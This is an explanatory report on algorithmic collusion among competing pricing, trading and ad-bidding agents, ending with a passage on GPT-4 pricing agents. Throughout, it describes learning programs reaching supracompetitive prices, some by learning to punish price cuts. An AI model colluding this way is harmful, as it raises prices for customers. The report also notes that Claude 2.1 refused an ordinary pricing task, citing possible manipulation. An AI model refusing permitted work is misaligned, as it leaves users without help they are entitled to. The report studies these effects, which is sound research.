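# Competing AI agents in trading, advertising auctions and recommender systems

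## Three markets where algorithms compete, and what collusion means

Firms in many markets now let software choose their prices, bids or orders. An investment firm's program decides what to pay for a share, an advertiser's program decides what to offer for a place on a web page, and a shop's program changes its prices when other shops change theirs. Rival firms often use software too, so each program (called an "agent") faces other programs, and some of them adjust to one another. Economists, computer scientists and regulators study these interactions because they can harm everyone else in the market even though nobody planned it.

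Competing agents raise two concerns. They may settle on supracompetitive outcomes, which are more profitable for them than competition would allow, such as high prices if they sell or low bids if they buy. They may also make a market unstable by reacting to one another's trades, so that a small shock grows into a large price move that no news about the asset would justify. *AI in Capital Markets*, an April 2026 factsheet from the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, warns that interacting models could raise trading costs through tacit collusion, and that models which are similar or use the same news can set off feedback loops. The two problems can occur separately, since a stable market can still have supracompetitive prices.

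### A trade, an ad slot and a ranked list

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that have not yet been matched. For a share that trades at around $10, a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, might post an offer to buy at $9.99 and an offer to sell at $10.01. A pension fund's software sends an order to buy 500 shares. The exchange matches it with the lowest offer to sell, which is the market maker's, and the fund pays $10.01 a share. A minute later somebody else sells 500 shares to the market maker at $9.99. The market maker has earned two cents a share, the difference between its two prices, which is called the spread. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) recounts that high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s.

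A rival can win the next order by offering to sell at $10.00, and this competition keeps the spread narrow. The spread cannot fall to zero, because some customers are informed traders, who know more than the market about what the asset is worth. A market maker who sells at $10.01 to a buyer who knows the share will soon fetch $10.20 loses 19 cents a share, and the spread has to cover such losses. Informed traders also compete among themselves. Heavy buying pushes the price up and reveals what they know, so they would earn more as a group if each of them traded a little less.

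The ad market works on a shorter timescale. When a reader opens a news page with an empty ad slot, an ad exchange offers the slot to bidders while the page loads. Many advertisers use an autobidder, software that bids for them across many auctions. In *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe how the advertiser states a goal and some limits, and the software turns these into a separate bid for each slot, using a prediction of how well the ad will do there. Either the platform that sells the slots or an outside company may run the autobidder.

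Suppose a shoe shop's software predicts a 2% chance that a reader will buy, and a sale is worth $40 to the shop. The ad slot is then worth 80 cents to the shop, and the best rival bid is 50 cents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the shop can bid its full 80 cents and pay 50. Bidding less would not lower the price and could lose the shop the slot. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An 80-cent bid would leave no profit, so the shop does best by bidding just above 50 cents, if its software can estimate the rival bids. Google moved its ad exchange to the first-price format in 2019.

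In the third market, a shopper searches an online marketplace for a desk lamp. The platform's recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, scores the available lamps and puts some of them on the first screen. The shopper compares a few near the top and buys one. Each seller's pricing software tracks the other sellers' prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) notes that on Amazon such software can fetch the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. How much a seller gains from cutting its price depends partly on the ranking rule. At a lower price, more of the shoppers who see the lamp will choose it, and if the platform favours cheap products, more shoppers will see it.

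### How much of this is automated, and by what

"Automated" covers very different kinds of software. The simplest follows a rule that a person writes and that stays the same until a person changes it. Competition Policy International gives the example of a program that finds the lowest competing price and goes $1 below it. A learning algorithm changes its own behaviour as results come in. A language-model agent follows written instructions. A firm tells a large language model in ordinary words to maximise long-run profit and shows it recent prices and sales, and the model outputs a price. It needs no training period in that particular market, which removes one of the main obstacles to using learning algorithms.

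Of the three markets, trading has the most figures on the use of algorithms. Algorithms carried out about 75% of transactions on Dutch venues, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes market watch on algorithmic trading* (2023). In the United States, algorithms and order-routing software account for 43% of trading by investors such as asset managers, according to Markets Media's *US equities trading revenues jumped in 2025*. These figures are a weak measure of how often algorithms decide to trade, because many of the programs are not trading algorithms, which make that decision themselves, but execution algorithms, which break up and place an order after a person or another system has made it.

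Many trading algorithms use machine learning, but mostly in a supporting role. AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that at four large Dutch firms trading with their own money, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments relied on it. The models predicted a price, and separate trading logic then changed or cancelled orders. The underlying study, AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, found no reinforcement learning in 2022, though some firms expected to use it soon. This matters because most of the experiments on collusion study reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which action to take. By March 2026, about half of 323 surveyed Dutch institutions used AI or planned to within a year, according to AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), and the firms trading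 on their own account were also using it to optimise their strategies.

Automated buying is close to universal in advertising. Programmatic advertising, the trade's name for automated ad buying, brought in $134.8 billion in the United States in 2024, 18% more than the year before, according to IAB's *Internet Ad Revenue Report Full Year 2024* (2025). Mobile Marketing Reads' *Programmatic advertising poised to dominate global display ad market* reports EMARKETER's forecast that it would account for 90% of the world's spending on display ads by 2026. EMARKETER (2026) counts every display ad sold through automation, including those sold through a publisher's own software connection, so live auctions make up only part of the total.

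The evidence is thinnest for retail. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of about 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of vendors had automated their pricing in 2015. Newer evidence is indirect. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in the latest revision of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative-AI pricing tools. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2025), language models are appealing because they cost much less than other pricing models and more businesses can use them. None of this evidence shows what fraction of online prices are set by learning programs today.

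### Nash equilibrium, the cartel outcome and the collusion index

Nobody can call a price too high without a competitive price to compare it with. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, uses a small example. Two firms each choose a high or a low price, once, without seeing the other's choice, and earn these profits:

| | Firm B prices high | Firm B prices low |
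|---|---|---|
| **Firm A prices high** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Firm A prices low** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

If B prices high, A earns 4 by pricing low and only 3 by pricing high. If B prices low, A earns 2 by pricing low and only 1 by pricing high. A therefore does better by pricing low whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms pricing low is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only its own. If both priced high, each would earn 3 instead of 2. That is the cartel outcome, which gives the firms their largest joint profit, but in a single round either firm could earn 4 by switching to the low price.

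Now suppose the firms compete every week with no end in sight, and both respond to any undercutting with two weeks of low prices before returning to high ones. A firm that undercuts earns 4, then 2, then 2, for a total of 8 over three weeks, but it would have earned 9 by leaving its price alone. Undercutting is no longer profitable, so high prices are an equilibrium of the repeated game. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high in this way, without agreeing or communicating, because each expects undercutting to be punished.

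A repeated game has many equilibria, and some of them look just like a cartel, so equilibrium alone doesn't show that a market is competitive. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* (2026) spells out the usual convention, which is to use the equilibrium of a single round as the competitive benchmark. Prices at this benchmark can be well above cost. They are about 47% above cost in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, where two firms sell similar but not identical products.

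With both ends fixed, a collusion index places an outcome between them:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If each firm would earn a profit of 6 under competition and 10 in a perfect cartel, but actually earns 9, the index is (9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.75. The firms have captured three quarters of the extra profit a cartel would bring. An index of 0 means they earn the competitive profit, 1 means they earn the cartel profit, and a negative number means they earn less than they would under competition.

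Some researchers compute the index from prices instead of profits, which gives different values. In that same simulated market, a unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.473 and the monopoly price is about 1.925. If both sellers charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67, but the profit index is about 0.87 because profit barely changes as the price nears the monopoly level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports the price index, while Calvano and colleagues report the profit index, so part of the gap between their headline numbers comes from the choice of index.

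The index also doesn't show how much money is at stake. A cartel in that pricing market earns about 50% more than competing firms. In the standard model of two informed traders, which *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses, a cartel earns only 12.5% more. An index of 1 would therefore be a much bigger problem in the pricing market.

### How a Q-learning agent learns

Many of the experiments in this field use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each entry, written Q(s, a), is a running estimate of all the profit that will follow from taking action a in situation s. In the usual pricing experiment the situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the last round. With 15 possible prices that makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round the agent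 corrects exactly one of them, the entry for what it just did:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, s′ is the situation it is now in, and max Q(s′, a′) is the table's estimate for the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far each new result moves the old estimate, from not at all at 0 to replacing it entirely at 1. The discount factor δ is how much a unit of profit in the next round is worth now.

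In the two-price game, let α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Earning 3 in every round forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 60, and earning 2 forever is worth 40, so the entries should lie roughly in that range. Suppose both firms priced high last week, and the agent's entry for pricing low in that situation is 50. The agent prices low, its rival stays high, and the agent earns 4. The new situation is "I was low, my rival was high". The best entry there is only 44, because the rival has tended to cut its own price next. The term in brackets is therefore 4 + 0.95 × 44 = 45.8, and the updated entry for pricing low is 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × 45.8 = 49.37.

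So the agent made the largest profit in the table, but its estimate for undercutting went down. If the rival keeps responding with price cuts, that estimate can fall below the one for pricing high, and the agent will stop undercutting. The formula has no term for rivals or punishment. If δ had been 0, the bracket would have been just 4, and no later price war could have affected the estimate. Experimenters therefore often run short-sighted agents as a comparison, because if those agents keep prices high, the prospect of retaliation cannot be the cause.

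An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never learn about the others, so it must also explore, by trying actions that do not currently look best. Calvano and colleagues have the agent choose at random with probability e^(−βt) in round t. With β = 0.000004, one of their settings, that probability is still 67% after 100,000 rounds and falls to about 2% after a million. Learning is slow because the agent must visit each entry many times.

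A single Q-learner will, under suitable conditions, find the best policy in an environment that stays the same. This guarantee doesn't hold for two Q-learners facing each other, because each is part of the other's environment and changes it by learning or exploring. A price cut that looks like retaliation may be random exploration. Researchers have to run the two together to find out what they will do.

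### Two meanings of collusion

Suppose the pricing programs of two lamp sellers have settled at the profit of 9 from the example above, an index of 0.75, and one seller then cuts its price for a day. In one case, the other program responds with cuts of its own, and the first seller ends up worse off. In the other case, the other program doesn't react, and the first seller could have been earning more all along by charging less, but its software stopped trying low prices after a few bad early results. The prices and the index before the cut are the same in both cases. Researchers disagree about whether both count as collusion.

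Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn (2024) would include both. They define algorithmic collusion as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without humans having designed them to do so, a definition that Fish and colleagues quote and adopt. They kept it broad because they thought it premature to be more precise. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) uses the term similarly, for learning algorithms whose prices exceed the one-round equilibrium.

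The older definition, also Harrington's, is based on strategies. In 2018 Harrington wrote that collusion consists of strategies that reward a rival for keeping prices up and punish it for cutting them, and that high prices are the result of collusion, not collusion itself. Calvano and colleagues take the same view, citing an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak. In that study, Q-learners that chose quantities held back output, which raises prices, but they held back even more when they had no memory and no regard for the future. An agent without memory cannot punish a rival, so this looks like a failure to learn. *Clarification of ‘Algorithmic Collusion without Threats’* adds that if only one seller departs from competitive play, the outcome is non-competitive but is not collusion.

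The best argument for the broad definition is that customers pay the same price in either case. Calvano and colleagues reply that firms would soon drop software that grossly fails to maximise profit, so high prices that result from a blunder should not last long enough to concern the authorities. That seems too optimistic, because a firm can only drop bad software if it notices the profit it is missing, and if its rivals' programs make the same mistake, it has nothing better to compare its own with. Still, the broad definition omits information that anyone trying to fix the problem would need, so it helps to reserve "algorithmic collusion" for the wide sense and "tacit collusion" for the case with punishment.

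The choice matters most for remedies. If punishment keeps prices high, a regulator can target the punishment. Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that support supracompetitive prices, and proving violations by reading the code or testing how the program responds to different prices. This would remove the need to show an agreement between people, which competition law normally requires. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) presents a technical counterpart called CURB, which targets the threat of punishment rather than the resulting high prices.

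Neither would help with the lamp seller whose software had stopped trying low prices too early, because there is no retaliation to prohibit. In that case, the learning process has to be fixed. Tran and Yu found a similar case among Q-learners trading a simulated asset. The agents traded so cautiously that they moved 86% of the way from competition to the cartel outcome, yet when one was forced to trade harder, its rival did not respond, and trading harder was profitable. Random noise had made aggressive orders look bad, so the agents had abandoned them. The bias disappeared once the agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

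## How learning algorithms arrive at high prices

Most of what researchers know about why learning algorithms reach high prices comes from simulated pricing games, where they can calculate the competitive and cartel prices exactly, read every entry in each program's table, and force a program to cut its price to see what happens. Some programs learn to retaliate against price cuts, while others fail to learn that a price cut would be profitable. In other models, prices rise without retaliation or mistakes, because of how quickly firms reprice or because one firm commits to its software before the other.

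### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at the cartel price and 6 at the competitive price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for a single round, after which the other charges the competitive price for good and both earn 6. With δ again as the discount factor, keeping the price up forever is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

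15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that undercutting does not pay if 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 6δ. This simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. The seller gains 5 now and loses 4 in every later round, so it must give later rounds enough weight for the losses to outweigh the gain. For any cartel profit C, undercutting profit D and competitive profit N, the condition is δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N).

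Most firms that use pricing software would easily meet this condition. A seller that changes its price hourly or daily barely discounts the next round, so its δ is close to 1. A short punishment can also be enough. With δ = 0.95, two rounds at the competitive price cost the undercutter 7.41 in present value, more than the 5 it gained.

But the condition shows only that high prices can be an equilibrium. Charging the competitive price in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is, and the condition doesn't explain how two programs with no information about the market would end up at one rather than the other. According to the literature review in Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018), Kühn and Tadelis, and separately Schwalbe, argued that rivals would realistically need illegal communication to solve this coordination problem.

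### Programs that learn to punish

Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learners could solve it by trial and error. The researchers used the two-seller market and one-round memory described earlier, with δ at 0.95 and 15 prices ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. A session ended when each program's preferred price in all 225 situations had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds. This took from 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how much the programs explored. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

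Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. It was 0.85 for the combination examined most closely. In just over a quarter of the sessions with that combination, both sellers ended up charging the same constant price. In the others, they charged different prices or moved through short cycles.

To find out what held the prices up, the researchers ran deviation tests. They forced one program to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round, then let it return to its learned strategy. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the most common shared price, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. That is still above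 the competitive price of 1.47, so the punishment was milder than the one in the calculation above. But it made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the undercutter lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average.

The response to small price cuts is the best evidence that the programs were punishing cuts, and not just returning to their resting point as any stable system does after a disturbance. After a small cut, both programs went below the cut price in the next round before they came back up, which a system that was simply drifting back would not do. The program that the researchers had forced to cut also kept its price down in the next round, although its rival's last price had been high. That makes sense only if its table already reflected the price war that usually follows a cut.

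The controls also support this reading. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. For permanent punishment, the condition derived above gives a threshold for δ of about 0.4 in this market. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the exact competitive price not being among the 15 options. But the index rose a little as δ fell further, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues think this happens because a lower δ also changes how fast the programs learn.

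Permanent punishment, which economists usually assume in theory, never appeared. The programs had instead learned strategies that could withstand each other's exploratory price changes. A program that explores will sooner or later undercut its rival by accident, and permanent retaliation would then keep both sellers at low prices.

In about half of the sessions, each program's behaviour was the best response to the other's, and on average the programs missed only 0.2% of the available profit. So a firm whose program has finished learning would gain almost nothing by replacing it with a cleverer one, at least while its rival's program stays the same. The programs were much less consistent in situations they rarely met, where punishing the other program was often not the best choice.

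Adding sellers reduced collusion, but less than in older laboratory experiments with people, where tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost absent with four or more. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. A third seller that kept entering and leaving the market reduced collusion more than a permanent one, bringing the index below 0.60 and making undercutting profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

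### Taking turns

In Calvano and colleagues' market, both sellers set their prices simultaneously, which real shops rarely do. In Klein's version, two Q-learners take turns, so each price stands for two rounds while the rival responds. The products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Each program bases its price only on the rival's current price, not on its own previous one. The programs can still punish undercutting, because the rival's low price shows that it has undercut and is also the price the program must respond to.

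In Klein's simulations with seven possible prices and 500,000 rounds of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark, and 241 of those reached the full cartel profit. The benchmark was the most competitive price cycle that theory allows when sellers take turns setting prices, which already gives them about half the cartel profit. In the 241 cartel runs, Klein forced one program to undercut. Prices spiralled down, the undercutter lost more than it had gained, and after a few rounds the price jumped back to the monopoly level.

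When the programs have 25 prices to choose from, equilibria almost disappear. Prices fall in small steps until one program jumps back up to a high price and the decline begins again. This pattern, called an Edgeworth cycle, is common in petrol markets. Average profits stay above the benchmark, but the same program always makes the costly jump while the other waits and then undercuts it. The program that jumps could earn more with a different strategy, so at least part of the high price now comes from its failure to find one. Changing costs make coordination even harder. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, which extends Klein's model, found that when costs are uncertain enough, only price wars remained.

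### Programs that never find out undercutting would pay

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) had two programs sell an identical product, which cost 2 to supply, to buyers who would pay up to 10. The programs gave the future no weight, so the threat of later punishment could not deter price cuts. The only equilibrium price is just above 2. Programs that learned only from the price they had charged settled on prices far above that. When the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned in the same round, they quickly reached the competitive price.

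The cause is out-of-date information. These programs commonly start with estimates that are much too high for every price, so that each disappointing result leads them to try another price. Suppose seller A tries 7.90 a few times while seller B happens to be charging 5. A sells nothing, and its estimate for 7.90 drops towards zero. Later both sellers happen to try 8, and they share the market and earn 3 each for as long as they stay there. A could now earn 5.90 by charging 7.90, because it would win every buyer, but its estimate for 7.90 still reflects the results from when B charged 5. Each seller stays at 8 as long as its estimates for all other prices are below 3.

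Researchers disagree about how easy this is to fix. Asker and colleagues found that adding random exploration to the high starting estimates lowered prices only a little. Telling the programs that customers buy less as prices rise lowered them much more, because each result then also gave the programs some information about prices they had not charged. The study also found that five sellers showed little tendency to settle at high prices.

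*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) attributes high prices among programs without memory to their high starting estimates. In its test of a similar market, where cost was 1, these programs ended up charging well above cost if they started with high estimates, but almost always reached 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, if they started with neutral estimates and explored at random. Programs that had memory and gave weight to future profits also reached high prices through random exploration, but in their case a test deviation from those prices triggered punishment. The note calls this "genuine" collusion and the high prices reached without memory "spurious" collusion.

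These results are compatible, since Asker and colleagues kept the high starting estimates and Calvano and colleagues removed them. But genuine and spurious collusion can occur together. When Asker and colleagues gave their programs memory and a concern for the future, prices rose as expected, but a large part of the increase remained in versions that could not respond to past prices. An index of 0.85 can therefore result partly from punishment and partly from error, and a deviation test that finds punishment doesn't show how much of the price is due to it.

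Studies of other settings also point to poor exploration. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that buy and sell electricity stored in batteries, and found that seemingly collusive behaviour could come from imperfect exploration rather than cleverness. The over-cautious traders in Tran and Yu's simulated market had a similar problem. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, go further and argue that more sophisticated algorithms might make markets more competitive. In their simulations, some of the more sophisticated programs exploited the seemingly collusive ones.

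### Experiments that happen at the same time

A seller can also explore many prices and still draw the wrong conclusion if its rival explores in step with it. Suppose two sellers have a unit cost of $2 and share 100 customers a day, who buy from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. Each seller sells 50 units whether both charge $9 or both charge $6, but earns $350 at the higher price and $200 at the lower one. Each therefore learns that raising its price loses no customers. A single day with one seller at $8.90 and the other at $9 would correct this, because the cheaper seller would earn $690, but the two always charge the same price.

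Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020), whose work Klein summarises, found high prices in simulations of a popular method called upper confidence bound (UCB). For each price, a UCB program takes the average profit so far and adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried, then charges the price with the highest total. The calculation doesn't include the rival's prices. The rule has no random element, so two such programs with similar results tend to test the same prices at the same times, and neither learns how much it could gain by undercutting the other. Random variation in demand disrupts this pattern because it makes the two programs' records differ.

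It is unclear how robust the UCB result is. Klein points out that an earlier result of the same kind, for firms that choose quantities, no longer held after minor changes to the profits, and suspects that this one might not either.

Banchio and Mantegazza found a related effect in Q-learners without memory, as Calvano and colleagues explain in the 2023 note. In the two-price game from earlier, both sellers earn 3 if they price high and 2 if they price low, and a lone undercutter earns 4. While both price high, an occasional experiment with the low price earns 4, so the programs' estimates of what the low price earns rise until both switch to it. Each then earns only 2, the estimates fall, and both return to the high price. The programs can keep alternating between high and low prices, although always pricing low is the only equilibrium for sellers without memory. The effect depends on the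 programs correcting one estimate at a time, and it disappears if they explore more.

### Repricing speed and commitment

In the models so far, high prices come from punishment or from some failure of learning. In Brown and MacKay's (2020) model, which Klein also reviews, prices are high because one firm can change its price more often than the other, even though both know the market perfectly and neither makes a mistake.

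Prices can rise when one seller updates its price more often than its rival. Suppose each seller's sales are 12 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and costs are zero. If both set prices at once, each charges 4.00 and earns 32. Suppose instead that seller A sets its price once a week while B's software resets its price every hour, always choosing the most profitable response, which is (12 + A's price) ÷ 4. If A cuts its price, B cuts too, so A gains fewer customers than it would if B's price stayed fixed. If A raises its price, B follows part of the way. A's best price is now 4.29, B responds with 4.07, and their profits rise to 32.1 and 33.2. Brown and MacKay showed that firms would choose unequal speeds on their own, and prices they collected from online retailers fitted the model.

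B's software does only what is best for B in each hour. It isn't punishing anyone here, so a rule against retaliation would not apply to it. Better exploration would not change what it does either.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extended the idea to learning algorithms. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) cites this line of work as evidence that collusive equilibria can exist without explicit threats when one player commits first and the other responds. To see how this is possible, suppose two sellers with no costs offer the same product at whole-dollar prices to a buyer who will pay up to $10. Seller A uses a program that learns which price earns the most against B's prices. Seller B ignores A and tosses a coin every day, charging $10 for heads and $5 for tails.

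If A charges $9, it sells on half of the days and averages $4.50 a day. If A charges $4, it sells every day but earns only $4. No other price does better than $9, so A's program learns to charge $9. The buyer pays $9 on half of the days and $5 on the rest, an average of $7, although the competitive price is about $1. B averages $2.50 a day. B could undercut A by charging $8 every day, but A's program would then learn to charge $7 and B would sell nothing.

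B's prices don't depend on anything A does, so B can't be threatening A, and A's program is just maximising its own profit. The broad definition of algorithmic collusion covers this case if the sellers' software arrived at it without anyone planning it, but the definition based on strategies does not. Anyone looking for punishment would find none, whichever definition they used.

### Would this happen outside a simulation?

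In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that the experiments with Q-learning give competition authorities little reason to worry. They argue first that Q-learning takes too long to reach a collusive equilibrium to matter to a firm trying to make money. At one price change an hour, a million rounds take 114 years.

Second, they argue that the experiments assume a strange amount of coordination, since both firms start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings and list of prices. The first alternative pricing rule that the researchers tried earned more against Q-learning than Q-learning itself did, so a self-interested firm would not keep using Q-learning. They think competitors who all stick with such a poor choice have probably made an explicit agreement, which the law already covers.

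Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of the speed problem. Profits in their experiment began to rise long before the programs settled, and a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing each trained program with one it had not trained against. The profit index fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its original opponent. The index then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time, though this still took tens of thousands of rounds.

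A better algorithm might also learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price is and another chooses the price. What the program learns from charging 1.80 also changes its estimates for 1.79 and 1.81, whereas Q-learning treats them as unrelated. Soft actor-critic also explores less in situations where the best price is already clear. In the same market, such programs could learn to punish price cuts within about 50,000 rounds, which is faster than Q-learning but would still take about six years if prices were set hourly.

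Frick's results are weaker than the headline suggests. The profit index averaged about 0.30, while two sellers who picked prices at random would score about 0.40. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. But it was unprofitable in 41% of them after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain from undercutting, so passing the test doesn't by itself show that a program has learned to collude. The better evidence comes from the runs that passed with high prices, where the rival cut its price for a round and then both programs gradually raised their prices together. In the runs that failed, undercutting typically gained only a few hundredths of a percent, which a firm would hardly notice.

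Frick also mentions that another widely used method, proximal policy optimisation, reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly prices. But those programs had not learned to punish, and charged high prices whatever the rival did. This suggests that the learning failures economists tend to dismiss as spurious may be a more immediate risk than punishment, at least until a rival finds out that it can undercut.

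Luo and colleagues ask whether a sensible firm would choose such software. They first trained 1,000 Q-learners in pairs and sorted them by how much profit they earned with their training partner and how well they did against an opponent that exploited them as much as possible. Then they had two firms each choose a type of program and a learning rate, from ten options. The chosen programs, which had not trained together, played each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, as they can on Amazon. Finally, the researchers looked for choices that neither firm would want to change, given the other's choice.

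When both firms had a unit cost of 1, their equilibrium choices of program led to high prices. In one equilibrium, both firms picked programs that colluded easily and adapted quickly, and the index reached about 0.70. In another, they mixed several types, including ones that were hard to exploit, and the index was about 0.50. So collusive software can be a rational choice, and can work within months if the firms have trained it beforehand. The result held under small changes to the learning rates, which partly addresses the complaint about identical settings.

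The same study also supports some of the scepticism. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, the cheaper firm did better with a competitive program and collusion didn't last. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 with one firm's cost at half the other's, but they had given both firms the same algorithm and the same settings. If the programs began with low expectations of cooperation, the index fell too. And programs trained with UCB colluded well with their training partners but were often easy to exploit. (Luo and colleagues also tested language models, which raise questions of their own.)

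The objection therefore works well against Q-learners that start untrained in a live market. It is less convincing against software that firms have trained in advance, although Luo and colleagues treated training as free and used the same costs and demand in training as in the game. A real firm's simulator would be less accurate. The objection also doesn't address Brown and MacKay's mechanism, which needs no learning and would begin to work as soon as one firm repriced faster than another.

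### What happened at German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce, because firms rarely say what software they use. Klein cites a 2017 European Commission inquiry that found most online retailers tracked competitors' prices, and two thirds of those automatically adjusted their own in response. The study of best-selling Amazon products that counted automated sellers in 2015 found that products with algorithmic pricing tended to cost more. But those products also sold more, so the comparison can't show that the software raised the prices.

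The most informative study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, covers petrol stations in Germany between 2016 and 2019. They had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred when each station adopted it from changes in how the station set its prices. They also had to correct for stations choosing whether to adopt. A well-managed station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons, and a simple comparison would wrongly attribute those extra earnings to the software.

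Margins rose after adoption only at stations that had local competitors. According to Klein, the 2020 version of the study found that when two competing stations both adopted, their margins rose by 28% on average. Frick describes the increase in the 2023 version as almost a third, and adds that margins did not change significantly when only one competitor adopted. The margin is the gap between price and cost, so the price at the pump rises by a much smaller percentage. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28% higher margin adds a little over 2 cents, or 1.6% of the price.

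Margins rose only where stations using the software competed with each other, which rules out some harmless explanations. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better or cutting costs, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors and at stations that were the only ones in their area to adopt it.

The study can't show which of the mechanisms was at work, a limitation that Calvano and colleagues say is typical of such research. Margins rose gradually over a couple of years, which could mean that the programs were learning to coordinate, but a study of petrol stations where people set the prices found that collusion took about as long to develop. Two years also allowed far fewer rounds of pricing than the programs in simulations needed. Stations changed their prices about once an hour, which gives some 17,500 rounds, a third of what Frick's programs needed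 and about a fiftieth of what Q-learning typically takes. If the stations' software did learn to keep prices high, it probably either had a head start from earlier training or human-written rules, or got there by one of the routes that don't involve punishment.

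## Language models as pricing and bidding agents

Large language models have this kind of head start. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including textbook accounts of how rival firms set prices, so a seller can ask one for a price on its first day in a new market, without the long training that a Q-learner needs. The same model can also price products or bid for ad slots if given different instructions, whereas a Q-learner's training is of little use outside one market. Fish and colleagues wanted to know whether software without these two limitations would still set high prices.

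### One changed sentence

In the experiment, two agents set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners, where a unit costs $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the cartel price is about $1.92. Both agents ran on GPT-4 (version 0613), the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three attempts, once explaining that its advice might help manipulate prices.

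Each run lasted 300 rounds, which is less than two weeks at one price change an hour. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so each agent received a new prompt every round. The prompt gave the agent's goal, its unit cost, a maximum price, and both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds. It also included the plans and insights the agent had written in the previous round. The agent then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The prompt did not include the demand formula or mention that the rival was also a program, and the agents could not exchange messages.

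The researchers compared two sets of instructions, P1 and P2. Under both, the agent's top priority is long-run profit, and it should try many different pricing strategies. P1 adds that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. P2 allows risky or aggressive experiments and includes a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

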